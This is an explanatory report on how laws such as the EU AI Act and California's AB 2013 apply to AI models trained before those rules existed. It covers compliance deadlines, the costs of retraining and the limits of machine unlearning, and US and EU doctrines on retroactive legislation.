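# How regulators treat AI models trained before the rules governing them existed

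## What it means for a rule to come after a model

A legacy model is an AI model that was trained or released before a rule that now governs it began to apply. Legacy models are common because large models are slow and expensive to train and can stay in use for years, while much of the law is recent. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties phase in over several years. Some laws exempt legacy models until someone modifies them, some give developers time to comply, and others apply immediately. Occasionally, an authority has ordered a company to destroy a model it had already built.

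Mistral Small 3.1 is an example of a model released before a rule took effect. The Paris company Mistral AI released it on 17 March 2025, both as a download and through its own servers (*Mistral Small 3.1*, 2025). The model takes in text and images and has 24 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mistral AI’s newest model packs more power in a much smaller package* (2025). The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models (models able to do many different tasks) began to apply on 2 August 2025, four and a half months after the release.

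By then Mistral had gathered the data, trained the model and published the files. The EU could have left the model alone, or it could have demanded documentation of the training data, new safety tests, labels on the model's output, withdrawal of the model from the market, or retraining without certain material. Some of these demands concern acts Mistral had already completed, while others concern acts that it and its customers would continue to repeat every day.

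### How developers make and release a model

A model's behaviour comes from its weights (often called parameters), the numbers it learns in training. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model a huge amount of text, has it predict each next token (a word or a fragment of one), and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Google released a comparable family of models in the same month as Mistral, and says in *Introducing Gemma 3* that it pre-trained the 27-billion-parameter version on 14 trillion tokens.

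Post-training adjusts the same weights using more selective data, so that the model follows instructions and answers questions instead of only continuing a text. Google's post-training had four parts. In one, the model learned from the outputs of a larger model. The other three used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, with rewards based in turn on human preferences, automated feedback on mathematics, and the results of running code. Mistral published two versions of its model, a "base" version produced by pre-training and an "instruct" version produced by post-training. Removing the influence of particular data after training, which researchers call unlearning, is a separate and harder problem.

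Developers release models in two main ways. The weights of a hosted model stay on the provider's computers, and customers reach the model through a website or an API, which lets one program call another. The provider can change the model or switch it off, sometimes quickly. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a study of how to audit hosted models, found that providers promise anywhere from no notice to six months' notice before a shutdown, and that Mistral gave users of one larger model three months instead of the promised six. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot take them back.

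Mistral AI released Mistral Small 3.1 both as a hosted service and as a download. Its *Mistral Small 3.1* documentation page lists a retirement date of 30 November 2025, so the company hosted the model for about eight and a half months. Retirement doesn't affect downloaded copies, which can run on a single consumer graphics card or a Mac with 32 gigabytes of memory. Other companies also host the model. Google Cloud's *Mistral Small 3.1 (25.03)* page lists a release date of 18 March 2025 and includes a European region among the options. An order to Mistral to withdraw the model would therefore affect only some of the places where it runs.

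EU law also separates a model from an AI system. Under Recital 97 of the AI Act, a model becomes a system only when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. A chatbot is a system with a model inside it. An AI agent is usually a system too, according to the European Commission, because it will normally have some kind of interface. Models and systems have separate rules with separate dates. If a company builds a tool for screening job applicants on Mistral Small 3.1 and first sells it in 2028, the system would be new even though the model is old, so the Act's duties for high-risk uses would apply to it in full.

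### The acts a rule can attach to

A rule about AI can apply to any of six acts: collecting data, training a model, first releasing it, continuing to offer it, using it, and generating output. The examples in the table below come from two EU documents. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are not binding but set out how the Commission means to enforce the AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026.

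| Act | Example of a rule | Effect of a new rule of this kind on an old model |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Respect a rightholder's reservation of rights under EU copyright law | Misses it, since the developer has finished collecting |
| Training | Notify the Commission when a planned training run will pass 10²⁵ FLOP | Misses it, unless training continues |
| First release | Appoint a representative in the EU before releasing a model there from abroad | Misses it, unless the law deals with earlier releases expressly |
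| Keeping on offer | Assess serious risks continuously throughout the model's life | Catches it while the provider still offers it |
| Use | Do not use an AI system to make realistic sexual images of a person without consent | Catches it whenever someone uses it that way |
| Output | Mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that machines can detect the marking | Catches new output, whatever the age of the model |

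The AI Act ties most of its duties for general-purpose models to "placing on the market", which means making a model available in the EU for the first time, whether by download, through an API or inside a chatbot. Two models that finished training in the same week of June 2025 can therefore have different deadlines. If one was released in July and the other in September, the first developer has until August 2027 to comply, while the second owed the duties from the day of release, although the Commission could not fine anyone before 2 August 2026. The second developer was not exempt for having trained the model before the duties took effect, but was invited to tell the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, about any difficulty in complying.

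Even the date of first release can be disputed. Recital 97 leaves out models that a company uses purely internally, provided that the use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. The European Commission accordingly counts some internal use as placing on the market. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) examines this wide reading mainly as a way of bringing unreleased models under the Act. But a company that already ran a service on an unreleased model in early 2025 might use the same reading to argue that the model was on the market before August and deserves the later deadline.

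Developers keep adjusting their models after release, which raises a similar difficulty. The Commission treats a model as beginning with its large pre-training run and counts everything the same provider later does to it as part of the same model. On this view, more post-training in 2026 would not turn a model from March 2025 into a new one. An outside company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only if the change is significant, and the Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training computation.

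A law can also use a fact about past training to decide who owes a duty today, without regulating the training itself. The AI Act does this with computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps of training. In the guidelines, a model that generates language and took more than 10²³ FLOP to train will normally count as general-purpose. Above 10²⁵ FLOP the Act presumes "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models that brings heavier duties. For many language models the Commission accepts the estimate

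C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is the training computation, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. With 24 billion parameters, a model passes the lower threshold at about 0.7 trillion tokens and the upper one at about 69 trillion. Mistral's announcement gives no token count. But if the company used anything like the 14 trillion that Google used for a model of similar size, Mistral Small 3.1 is a general-purpose model and falls well short of the presumption of systemic risk. Its age makes no difference to that calculation.

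### New rules, and old rules applied late

The AI Act is a new rule in the plain sense that legislators wrote it when many of the models it covers already existed, and they had to decide how to treat those models. The same is true of AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to disclose what data they trained on.

By contrast, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, has applied since May 2018, nearly seven years before Mistral Small 3.1 came out. Copyright law is far older. Neither was written with large language models in mind, and regulators and courts took years to begin working out how they apply to training. Suppose a data protection authority decides in 2025 that a company had no lawful basis for scraping personal data from the web in 2021. The authority would be applying a rule that was already in force when the company did the scraping.

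That is not retroactive in the strict sense, which requires a rule that changes the legal consequences of acts completed before it was made, though courts have more exact tests. Developers may well still experience it as retroactive. A company that trained in 2021 had no ruling to go by, has already spent the money, and may be unable to comply without starting again. The complaint is strong where an authority had earlier published the opposite view, or knew of the practice for years without objecting.

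The argument for leniency is much weaker when the text was reasonably clear and the developer gambled that nobody would enforce it. Leniency would then favour that developer over a competitor who paid for licences or left the doubtful data out. And if general laws had to be restated for every new technology, they would not cover technologies their drafters had failed to imagine, which is hard to reconcile with writing laws in general terms.

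New rules often include a clause on what already exists, whereas an old rule's transition period has usually ended long ago. Extra time under the new law does not extend to the old one. Mistral, for example, has extra time to comply with the AI Act but not with data protection law, because the amended Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, apart from narrow exceptions, and the Commission's guidelines interpret only the AI Act.

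Some duties combine new and existing requirements. The AI Act requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including the reservations that rightholders can make under a 2019 directive. The duty to have a policy is new, but the copyright rules behind it already applied when Mistral was training.

### Five ways to treat an old model

Once a rule does reach legacy models, legislators and authorities have five main ways of treating them. Several can appear in the same law.

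- Exemption until changed, often called grandfathering: the rule leaves the old model or system alone until somebody alters it enough. Under *Article 111* of the amended AI Act, most high-risk systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin stay outside them until their design changes significantly.
- Grace period: the rule applies in full, but later. The same article gives providers of general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027.
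- Immediate continuing duty: the rule governs what people do with the model from now on, whenever the developer trained it. The European Commission (2025) takes this view of the AI Act's list of banned practices, which it applies to all AI systems regardless of release date.
- Look-back duty: the developer must now document or disclose something it did before the rule. California's *Civil Code section 3111*, the operative part of AB 2013, required developers to post a summary of their training data by 1 January 2026, for systems released as far back as 1 January 2022.
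- Order undoing past training: an authority makes the developer destroy the model or remove what it learned. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, ordered the photo app company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos.

How much these burden a developer depends a good deal on the model. A look-back duty doesn't require changes to the weights, but the developer needs records to comply with it. The law firm Perkins Coie warned that AB 2013 might force developers to compile documentation retrospectively, since many had assembled their training sets piecemeal. A grace period can last longer than the product. Mistral, for example, switched off its hosted version twenty months before the EU deadline.

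An order to withdraw a model is also different from an order to destroy it. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to request that a provider recall a general-purpose model from the market. After a recall, the developer can no longer offer the model but keeps the weights and can use them for research or to build a successor. A deletion order requires the company that receives it to delete its own copies of the weights.

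Mistral has a grace period for Mistral Small 3.1, after which it must account for training done before the rules applied. It published the model under Apache 2.0, a permissive open-source licence, and the Act exempts such models from most of the paperwork as long as they pose no systemic risk. Mistral probably still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content, both due by 2 August 2027. Article 111 makes no exception for retired models.

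## What can be changed in a model after training

Mistral can write a copyright policy and a summary of its training content without changing the model, but some other demands require changes to it. In rough order of increasing cost, a regulator can ask a developer for documentation, new tests, filters and usage limits, further post-training, unlearning, full retraining or withdrawal. The order is rough because withdrawing a hosted model takes almost no work but can be very expensive if customers depend on it.

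### Measures that leave the weights alone

A developer that kept records can easily document its training data after training, but nobody can recover a list of training documents from the model's weights. In *Explaining model disgorgement*, a guide for privacy professionals, LaLonde treats records of where the data came from as the starting point for any later remedy. A developer can leave someone's data out of the next training run only if it can find that data in its training set.

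New tests can be run on old models. A tester needs access to the model and enough chips to run it, and running the tests takes far less computation than training the model. But a test doesn't fix the problems it finds, so a regulator that orders one also has to decide what happens if the model fails.

Filters are usually the cheapest way to change what users receive. An output filter is a separate program, often a small model itself, that checks each answer and blocks unwanted ones. An input filter does the same with users' requests. A company can also add standing instructions to every conversation (a system prompt), or limit who may use the service and for what. These measures work regardless of when the model was trained, so a company can put a filter built this month in front of a model from 2023.

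Filters let some unwanted material through and block some harmless material. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that a filter also has to recognise what it blocks. To keep Spiderman out of a model's images, a company probably needs a classifier trained on pictures of Spiderman. To keep a person's details out of the answers, it may have to hold those details on file. If the legal objection is to possessing the data at all, a filter could make the problem worse.

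Filters are also part of the system around the model and aren't included with downloaded weights. Google Cloud could put a filter in front of its copy of Mistral Small 3.1, but someone could run the model on their own Mac without one.

### Further post-training

A developer that still has the weights can train the model further, for example on conversations in which it declines a certain kind of request. The change becomes part of the model, so it reaches everyone who uses the new version, including people who download it, but not those who keep the old one.

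The computation needed to change a model after training varies a lot. When legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90–99% of the computation used to train a model, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Post-training, which made up the rest, can now use a significant amount, so a regulator shouldn't assume that repeating all of it takes little computation, though a narrow correction ought to need much less than a full repeat.

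Post-training of this kind makes an output less likely but doesn't rule it out. It can also change answers on subjects the developer didn't mean to affect. The developer can't fully predict which subjects those will be, so it has to test the model again afterwards.

### Retraining from scratch

A developer can remove the influence of particular data with certainty by deleting the data from the training set and training a new model on what remains. Researchers often call this the "gold standard", but it removes only the data the developer finds, and it can be hard to define what to look for. For example, Bogen and colleagues ask whether a person's request that a company remove their photos covers family photos that include other people, or pictures in which the person is walking past in the background.

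Published estimates of the cost of training depend on what they include. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost $490 million and used 246 million hours of Nvidia H100 chip time and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million on all its final training runs in 2024, roughly a tenth of the $5 billion it spent on computation for research and development. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and other research. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs accounted for 22.6% and 12.3% of such spending.

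The gap between those totals makes retraining less expensive than it first appears. A company that has already built a model knows which methods work, so in principle it has to pay again only for the final run. If it has to leave out much of the data, however, those methods may no longer work, and it would have to repeat some of the experiments.

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI projected that the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 if costs kept rising at the same rate. That study included research staff, who made up 29–49% of development costs. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's estimates for hardware and energy alone. On that measure, the most expensive run by July 2026 still cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023.

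Epoch AI identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data to take more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Outside estimates like this may be too high for some companies. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, some of them much less, according to the Chinese technology news story *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026).

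Denain and Wu convert computation into money as follows:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

Denain and Wu assume a chip with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, and pre-training that achieves 15–35% of the peak speed. On those figures, 10²⁶ FLOP costs between about $120 million and $560 million. Reinforcement learning would cost more per operation because it uses chips less efficiently. If Mistral Small 3.1 trained on about 14 trillion tokens, it took about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and repeating that training would cost roughly $2 million to $11 million.

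Retraining an ordinary older model may cost little, and the largest developers could also afford to repeat a frontier training run. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and a run on the scale of Grok 4's would cost about 5% of that.

Retraining also takes time, which spending more can't easily shorten. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020. It estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a developer that started later could use better chips and algorithms to overtake them. On the current trend, frontier runs would reach this limit in about 2027. By comparison, California's privacy law gives a business 45 days to answer a deletion request,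 or 90 with an extension. A developer could save up requests and retrain once for all of them, but people who asked early would wait a long time.

Developers may also have little reason to retrain an old model. Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed to reach a given level of performance about threefold each year, which suggests that a developer could match a two-year-old model with roughly a ninth of the original computation. Most would rather spend the money on a better model. A retrained model also behaves differently from the one it replaces, and LaLonde warns that it may not work in products built around the original. The European Commission does not require providers of older general-purpose models to retrain them where doing so would be impossible or disproportionate.

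### Exact unlearning

Unlearning began as an attempt to get the effect of retraining with less computation. Because the software feeds in training data in random order, the same data can produce many different models. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) sets a strict standard, under which an unlearning method succeeds if it produces the same range of models, with the same probabilities, as training without the deleted data would have.

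Their method, SISA, meets this standard by preparing for deletion before training starts. The name stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated:

1. The developer divides the data into separate parts, called shards, so that each item is in only one.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, feeding in the data slice by slice and saving a copy of the weights before each new slice.
3. To answer a question, it combines the models' answers, for instance by majority vote.
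4. To delete an item, it goes back to the copy saved just before that item's slice and retrains that one model from there.

Suppose there are 20 equal shards. One deletion then means retraining on at most 5% of the data. Twenty deletions spread at random would affect about 64% of the shards, because each shard has a 0.95 chance of escaping any one deletion and

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

That assumes the developer handles all 20 requests together. If it handled them one at a time and ignored the saved copies, it would retrain 20 shards in total, as much work as training the whole model again. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding saves time only while the number of requests is below three times the number of shards. With 20 shards, that limit is 60 requests, which would affect about 95% of the shards.

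In tests with 20 shards of 50 slices each, the method handled eight deletions from a dataset of purchases 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and 18 deletions from a dataset of house-number images 2.45 times faster, losing less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, it handled 39 deletions only 1.36 times faster, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points because each model had seen too little data to learn the task well. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced the accuracy loss to about two points, but the deletion guarantee then doesn't cover the data used to train that starting model.

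SISA is of little use for legacy models, because the developer must divide the data before training. Bogen and colleagues note that developers cannot add such a method later to a model trained in the usual way, such as Meta's Llama 3 405B. Even for new models, SISA would be very expensive at the scale of modern language models. A law could require developers to prepare future models for data deletion, but it would not help with models already in use.

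### Approximate unlearning

Approximate methods adjust the finished weights to bring them close to what retraining would have produced. Some have a mathematical proof of how close they get, but researchers developed nearly all of those for simpler models, such as classifiers. For language models, developers mostly rely on methods without such a proof.

One of the simplest, gradient ascent, runs training backwards. Ordinary training lowers the model's prediction error, or loss L, by adjusting the weights w:

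w ← w − η∇L(w),

where ∇L is the slope of the loss and η sets the size of the step. Gradient ascent changes the minus to a plus for the unwanted text, so the model gets worse at predicting it. Too much of this damages everything else the model can do, so developers often train it at the same time on material they want it to keep. Other methods leave the weights alone and work through the prompt, which makes them closer to a filter than to deletion.

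A model that no longer gives an answer may still contain the information. *Measure, Don't Optimize*, a 2026 paper on forecasting recovery in LLM unlearning, cites evidence that supposedly forgotten information can remain in a model's internal states and that a short period of further training can bring it back. Such recovery is often possible, and recent evaluations test for it directly.

*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) scores methods on forgetting, resistance to recovery, and how useful the model remains. Its forgetting score is

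1 − (accuracy after unlearning ÷ accuracy before).

A model that answered 80% of the questions on a topic before unlearning and 20% afterwards would score 0.75. The benchmark also includes multi-step reasoning questions, which can show whether the model still uses a fact it no longer outputs. It then applies three recovery methods and measures how much of the lost knowledge returns. An unlearning method can score well on the first measure even if much of the knowledge is recoverable.

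The choice of measure can also make a method look more effective than it is. *Can LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) compared prompt-based methods with ones that change the weights, using the same starting model, data and measures for all. It found that the measures inventors of prompt-based methods had reported could substantially overstate how well those methods worked, and did not show that forgetting collapsed as the amount of material grew. The study also tested four weight-changing methods with adversarial questions and questions in other languages, since plain English questions may not reveal everything the model retains.

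Methods for removing material from a trained model have improved somewhat. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) introduced one called DareU and tested it with Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, and TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. When the researchers trained the models again on the forgotten material, those treated with older methods, including gradient ascent, quickly recovered it. Models treated with DareU were more resistant, but less so than models retrained without the material. DareU relies on a classifier that links outputs to training data. With a classifier that was right 88% of the time, answers scored 0.41 for overlap with the reference text on the material being removed and 0.80 on the material being kept. The target score for removed material is above zero, because a model that had never seen it would still get some words right.

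Invented authors are probably an easy case, because facts about them appear nowhere else in the training data, whereas a real person or a famous book appears in many other documents. For now, a regulator that accepts approximate unlearning from the developer of a large legacy model is accepting reduced risk without assurance that the data's influence is gone. LaLonde observes that where a law requires that assurance and retraining isn't feasible, an order to remove the data can amount to an order to destroy the model.

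### Removing data and preventing an output

Even if the influence of some training data could be removed completely, a model might still produce the same information. Bogen and colleagues separate two goals that people often call unlearning: removing the influence of training data and suppressing certain outputs. Achieving one does not guarantee the other. A person's address may remain in a model's weights even if the model never outputs it. A model may also generate a phone number that was not in its training data, because it has learned what phone numbers look like.

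The developers of CommonCanvas, an image generator, trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. The training set contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it included personal photographs of the character, such as ones from visits to Disney World. The model produces a recognisable likeness of Mickey Mouse when asked for one. A developer who tried to prevent this by removing data would have to decide how much to remove, and might end up removing other cartoon mice as well.

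The same difficulty arises with dangerous knowledge. A developer can delete a document that describes a particular pathogen, but a model might still derive a toxic compound's formula from ordinary school chemistry, and few people would want all chemistry removed from a model. Users can also supply missing information in their prompts. Some harms depend on what a person does with a harmless-looking answer, and no change to the model can control that.

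One reply is that this standard is too high. An international scientific report on AI safety, published in interim form in 2024, said only that unlearning "can help to remove certain undesirable capabilities", and an imperfect safeguard can still be worth having. Bogen and colleagues largely accept this. They expect courts and regulators to ask whether a developer made reasonable efforts, and they object mainly to treating unlearning as a complete solution. Their doubt that the techniques would improve much soon is easier to challenge, though DareU's results on a small benchmark are not enough to refute it.

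What the developer of a legacy model must do depends on what the rule protects. If the complaint is that people see certain material, filtering the model's output may be enough. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice required Google to remove links from search results shown in Europe, without necessarily requiring it to erase the underlying data. Filtering does not address a complaint that the company used someone's data without permission. Copyright claims can involve both complaints, and some claimants also argue that text a model has memorised is itself an unlawful copy.

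### Withdrawal

Withdrawing a hosted model avoids these technical problems, since the provider can switch it off for all users. Part of the burden falls on customers, who have to move their products to a different model and test them again. For an old model with few users, the burden may be small, and much less than the work of retraining the model.

A developer that has openly released a model's weights can do little to withdraw them beyond taking down its own download page and asking other hosts to do the same. An order to withdraw Mistral's hosted version of Mistral Small 3.1 would have no effect because the company has already retired it.

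## When law may reach back to past conduct

Even when a developer can change or withdraw an old model, the law may limit what an authority can demand. Courts in the United States and the European Union are much more suspicious of rules that attach new consequences to completed conduct, such as training a model in 2023, than of rules that govern future conduct, such as selling access to that model in 2027. Most of the leading cases concern factories, hospitals, coal mines and farms, because courts developed these doctrines long before large language models existed.

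### The presumption against retroactive statutes

Barbara Landgraf operated a machine that made plastic bags at a factory in Tyler, Texas, from 1984 to 1986. A colleague repeatedly harassed her, and she resigned and later sued. The trial court found that the harassment had happened but had not forced her out of the job, so under the federal employment law of the time she received nothing. In November 1991, while her appeal was pending, a new Civil Rights Act gave victims of intentional discrimination a right to damages and a jury trial, and Landgraf asked for both.

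She lost. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994) set out a test for federal statutes passed after the events in a case:

1. The court checks whether Congress expressly stated which past events the statute covers. If it did, the court follows the text.
2. If it did not, the court asks whether applying the statute would be retroactive. It would be if it took away rights a party had when it acted, made the party more liable for past conduct, or added new duties concerning completed transactions.
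3. A statute that would be retroactive does not apply to the case unless Congress clearly intended that result.

The 1991 Act provided only that it took effect on enactment. A 1990 bill had expressly covered earlier cases, but the President vetoed it, partly for that reason, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding the veto. The justices thought legislators had probably dropped the clause as part of a compromise.

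The Court then considered each part of the Act separately. The right to a jury is procedural, so by itself it could have applied to any later trial. Punitive damages are close to criminal punishment, and backdating them would have raised a serious constitutional question. Compensatory damages were harder to classify. Federal law had banned this kind of discrimination since 1964, so the Act did not make lawful conduct unlawful. The Court still held that the new damages would be retroactive, because they would add a liability to conduct that was already over. On this reasoning, a law that raises the penalty for an old breach of privacy law is also retroactive, even though the breach was already illegal.

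A statute can upset people's expectations or apply to a case that arose from earlier events without being retroactive. The clearest example is a statute that governs court orders about future conduct. In 1921, the Supreme Court applied a new law on injunctions to a picketing dispute that had started before Congress passed the law.

The presumption against retroactivity is only a guide to what Congress meant. Congress can override it by stating clearly that a law applies to past conduct, and *Landgraf* lists legitimate reasons for doing so, including responding to emergencies, correcting mistakes, and stopping people from evading a law just before it passes. A developer would be evading a law in this way if it rushed out a model to qualify for an exemption.

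### Agencies, and rules that devalue past investments

Agencies have less freedom than Congress to make retroactive rules. In 1981 the US health department changed how it calculated hospital wages when reimbursing hospitals under Medicare, a federal health insurance programme. A court struck the change down in 1983 because the department had not consulted the public. The department reissued the rule in 1984, backdated it to July 1981, and required seven hospitals to return more than $2 million. All nine US Supreme Court justices rejected the backdated rule in *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988). An agency generally cannot make retroactive rules unless Congress expressly gives it that power.

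In a separate opinion, Justice Antonin Scalia drew a distinction that is important for AI models. A rule has primary retroactivity if it changes the past legal consequences of past actions, as the hospital rule did. It has secondary retroactivity if it changes only future consequences but makes an earlier decision less valuable. Scalia's example was a tax on the future income of certain trusts, including trusts set up when that income was untaxed. The founders of those trusts would owe nothing for earlier years, but the trusts would be worth less to them than they had expected.

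Scalia thought that agencies could make rules of this kind but that courts could strike down unreasonable ones. He gave the example of a rule that makes a substantial past investment worthless when the investor had relied on the previous rule. No other justice signed the opinion, but lower courts have used the distinction.

Agencies can apply the law to past conduct more easily by deciding individual cases than by making rules. In *Bowen*, Scalia describes rulemaking as concerned with what the law will be, and adjudication with what it was. If a statute is open to interpretation and the agency has no earlier rule interpreting it, the agency can decide what the statute already required at the time of the conduct. Privacy and consumer protection authorities can do this in cases about models trained before AI rules existed.

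### How far Congress can go

When Congress writes a clearly retroactive statute, only the Constitution limits it, and that limit is lenient for laws about money and business. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining Co.* (1976) concerned a law that made coal companies pay benefits to miners disabled by black lung disease, including miners who had left the industry before the law existed. Twenty-two companies objected that the law charged them for conduct that had been legal and that they had not always known to be dangerous.

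The Court upheld the law. Anyone who challenges an economic law under the Due Process Clause, which protects people from arbitrary deprivation of property, must show that the legislature acted arbitrarily and irrationally. A law's retroactive effect needs its own justification. The justices said they would hesitate to accept deterrence or blame as that justification, because the companies might have relied on the law as it stood. But they accepted that Congress could spread the cost of the disease to companies that had profited from the miners' work. The companies also complained that newer competitors would escape the burden, and the Court replied that this was for Congress to decide.

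In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that the Coal Act of 1992 could not apply to Eastern Enterprises, but they could not agree on why. The Act made companies pay for the health care of retired miners they had once employed. Eastern had left coal mining in 1965, handing its mines to a subsidiary that it later sold. The government assigned it more than 1,000 retired miners, at an eventual cost that the parties put at $50 million to $100 million.

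Four of the five, led by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, considered the charge an unconstitutional taking of property. They reasoned that a law can be a taking if it places a severe retroactive burden on a small group that could not have anticipated it, and if that burden is out of proportion to what the group did. Justice Anthony Kennedy cast the fifth vote but wrote separately, rejecting the takings argument because the Act required Eastern to pay money without affecting any particular piece of property. He relied instead on due process, arguing that the miners' expectation of lifetime care came from agreements made long after Eastern had left the business. Unlike black lung in *Usery*, he argued, the charge was therefore not a cost of the company's own mining.

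The four dissenters agreed with Kennedy that due process was the right test, but thought the Act passed it because Eastern had employed these miners, helped create their expectation of care, and received about $100 million in dividends from its coal subsidiary after 1965. Five justices rejected the law as applied to Eastern, and a different five rejected the idea that a general duty to pay money is a taking. Kennedy was the only justice in both majorities. A developer could cite the result, but no majority agreed on the reasoning for it, and the developer would need facts about as extreme. A lower court soon declined to extend the ruling to a company facing about $5 million in hazardous waste cleanup costs.

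The Constitution also bans ex post facto laws, which punish people for acts they committed before the law existed. No government interest can justify an exception, but since *Calder v. Bull* in 1798 the Court has applied the ban only to criminal punishment. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in *Eastern* that he would be willing to reconsider this limit, but no other justice joined him.

A court can look at whether a penalty called "civil" is really punishment, but challengers rarely succeed. The Congressional Research Service's *Retroactive Legislation*, a guide for members of Congress, describes rulings that allowed retroactive civil penalties even when they exceeded the actual damage. The Supreme Court has also allowed states to put people on sex-offender registers for crimes they committed before the registers existed.

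### Legal certainty and legitimate expectations in the EU

The European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, applies two general principles. Legal certainty means that people must be able to find out what the law requires of them. The protection of legitimate expectations means that an authority may not disappoint an expectation it gave people good reason to hold. The practical reason, according to Bernitz in *Retroactive Legislation in a European Perspective*, is that people and businesses need to be able to assess the legal effects of an action before they begin it.

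The European Court of Justice set out the basic test in *Racke v Hauptzollamt Mainz* (1979), a dispute between an importer and a German customs office. A measure cannot bind people before they have had a chance to learn of it, so as a rule it cannot take effect from a date before its publication. It may do so only if its purpose demands the earlier date and it duly respects the legitimate expectations of the people affected. The court has repeated these conditions in later cases, including one on a transitional farm measure.

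The European Court of Justice (2005) accepted that the Netherlands could backdate a change to value added tax to stop a rush of tax-avoidance schemes while parliament considered the bill. The government had to have warned businesses clearly enough for them to understand how the change would affect them. A legislature worried about developers rushing to release models might use the same method, announcing early that any exemption for old models will cover only those released before the announcement.

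A new rule normally applies at once to the future effects of a situation that arose under an old rule. In 2002 the court considered the case of a Polish woman employed as a language assistant at a German university on a fixed-term contract from 1992 to 1996. A treaty provision against discrimination towards Polish workers took effect in 1994, and the court held that it governed her contract from that date.

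Businesses cannot usually claim a legitimate expectation that the rules will stay the same, but they have a better claim when an authority has encouraged them to act. Under a 1977 regulation, the EU paid dairy farmers to stop selling milk for several years. When some of them returned, it gave them production quotas based on their earlier output but cut by 40%. In Case C-189/89, the court found this unacceptable because the cut was more than twice the highest one applied to other farmers, and it affected these farmers precisely because they had agreed to stop selling. An AI developer would probably need something similar, such as a specific assurance from a regulator. A lack of objections in 2023 would support a much weaker claim.

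These principles give little protection against a new interpretation of an old law. When the European Court of Justice interprets a rule, its interpretation applies from the day the rule came into force, and the court rarely limits this. In *Temporal Aspects of the Interaction between National Law and EU Law*, Maciejewski and Theilen argue that the court has come to neglect legitimate expectations. They criticise *Dansk Industri*, a 2016 case in which the court did not let a private employer rely on a Danish rule it had followed, because the rule conflicted with EU law on age discrimination. The same approach would make it hard for a developer to defend its use of data by pointing to how people understood the GDPR when it trained its model.

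German constitutional law distinguishes more explicitly between closed and continuing matters. True retroactivity (*echte Rückwirkung*) changes the legal consequences of a matter that is already closed. It is normally unconstitutional unless people had to expect the change, the old law was too unclear to rely on, or there is an overriding public interest. Apparent retroactivity (*unechte Rückwirkung*) applies a new rule to a matter that began earlier and is still going on. It is normally allowed unless people's reliance on the old rule outweighs the reasons for the new one. The two correspond roughly to Scalia's primary and secondary retroactivity. If a model trained in 2023 is still on sale in 2027, its training is a closed matter, but its sale is still going on.

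A stricter rule applies to penalties. Under Article 49 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, nobody may be convicted of an act that was not a crime under national or international law when they committed it, or receive a heavier penalty than the law then allowed. The Charter adds that if the law later becomes milder, the lighter penalty applies. To decide whether a penalty is criminal, European courts consider the nature of the offence and the severity of the sanction as well as the penalty's legal label, so a large administrative fine on a company can count as criminal.

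### Three invented rules

Suppose a company trained a model in 2023 on text it had collected from the web. It broke no law in doing so, and it still sells access to the model. In 2027 a legislature considers three rules:

- a €10 million fine for having trained a model on such text in 2023 without permission;
- a duty to test any model still on offer for dangerous capabilities once a year;
- a ban on offering this particular model, which the law names, from 2028.

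#### The fine

An American statute that simply fined "anyone who trains" a model this way would not apply to the company, because under *Landgraf* it would cover only training done after enactment. If the statute expressly covered training in 2023, the company would need a constitutional argument. It would win if the court regarded the fine as criminal punishment.

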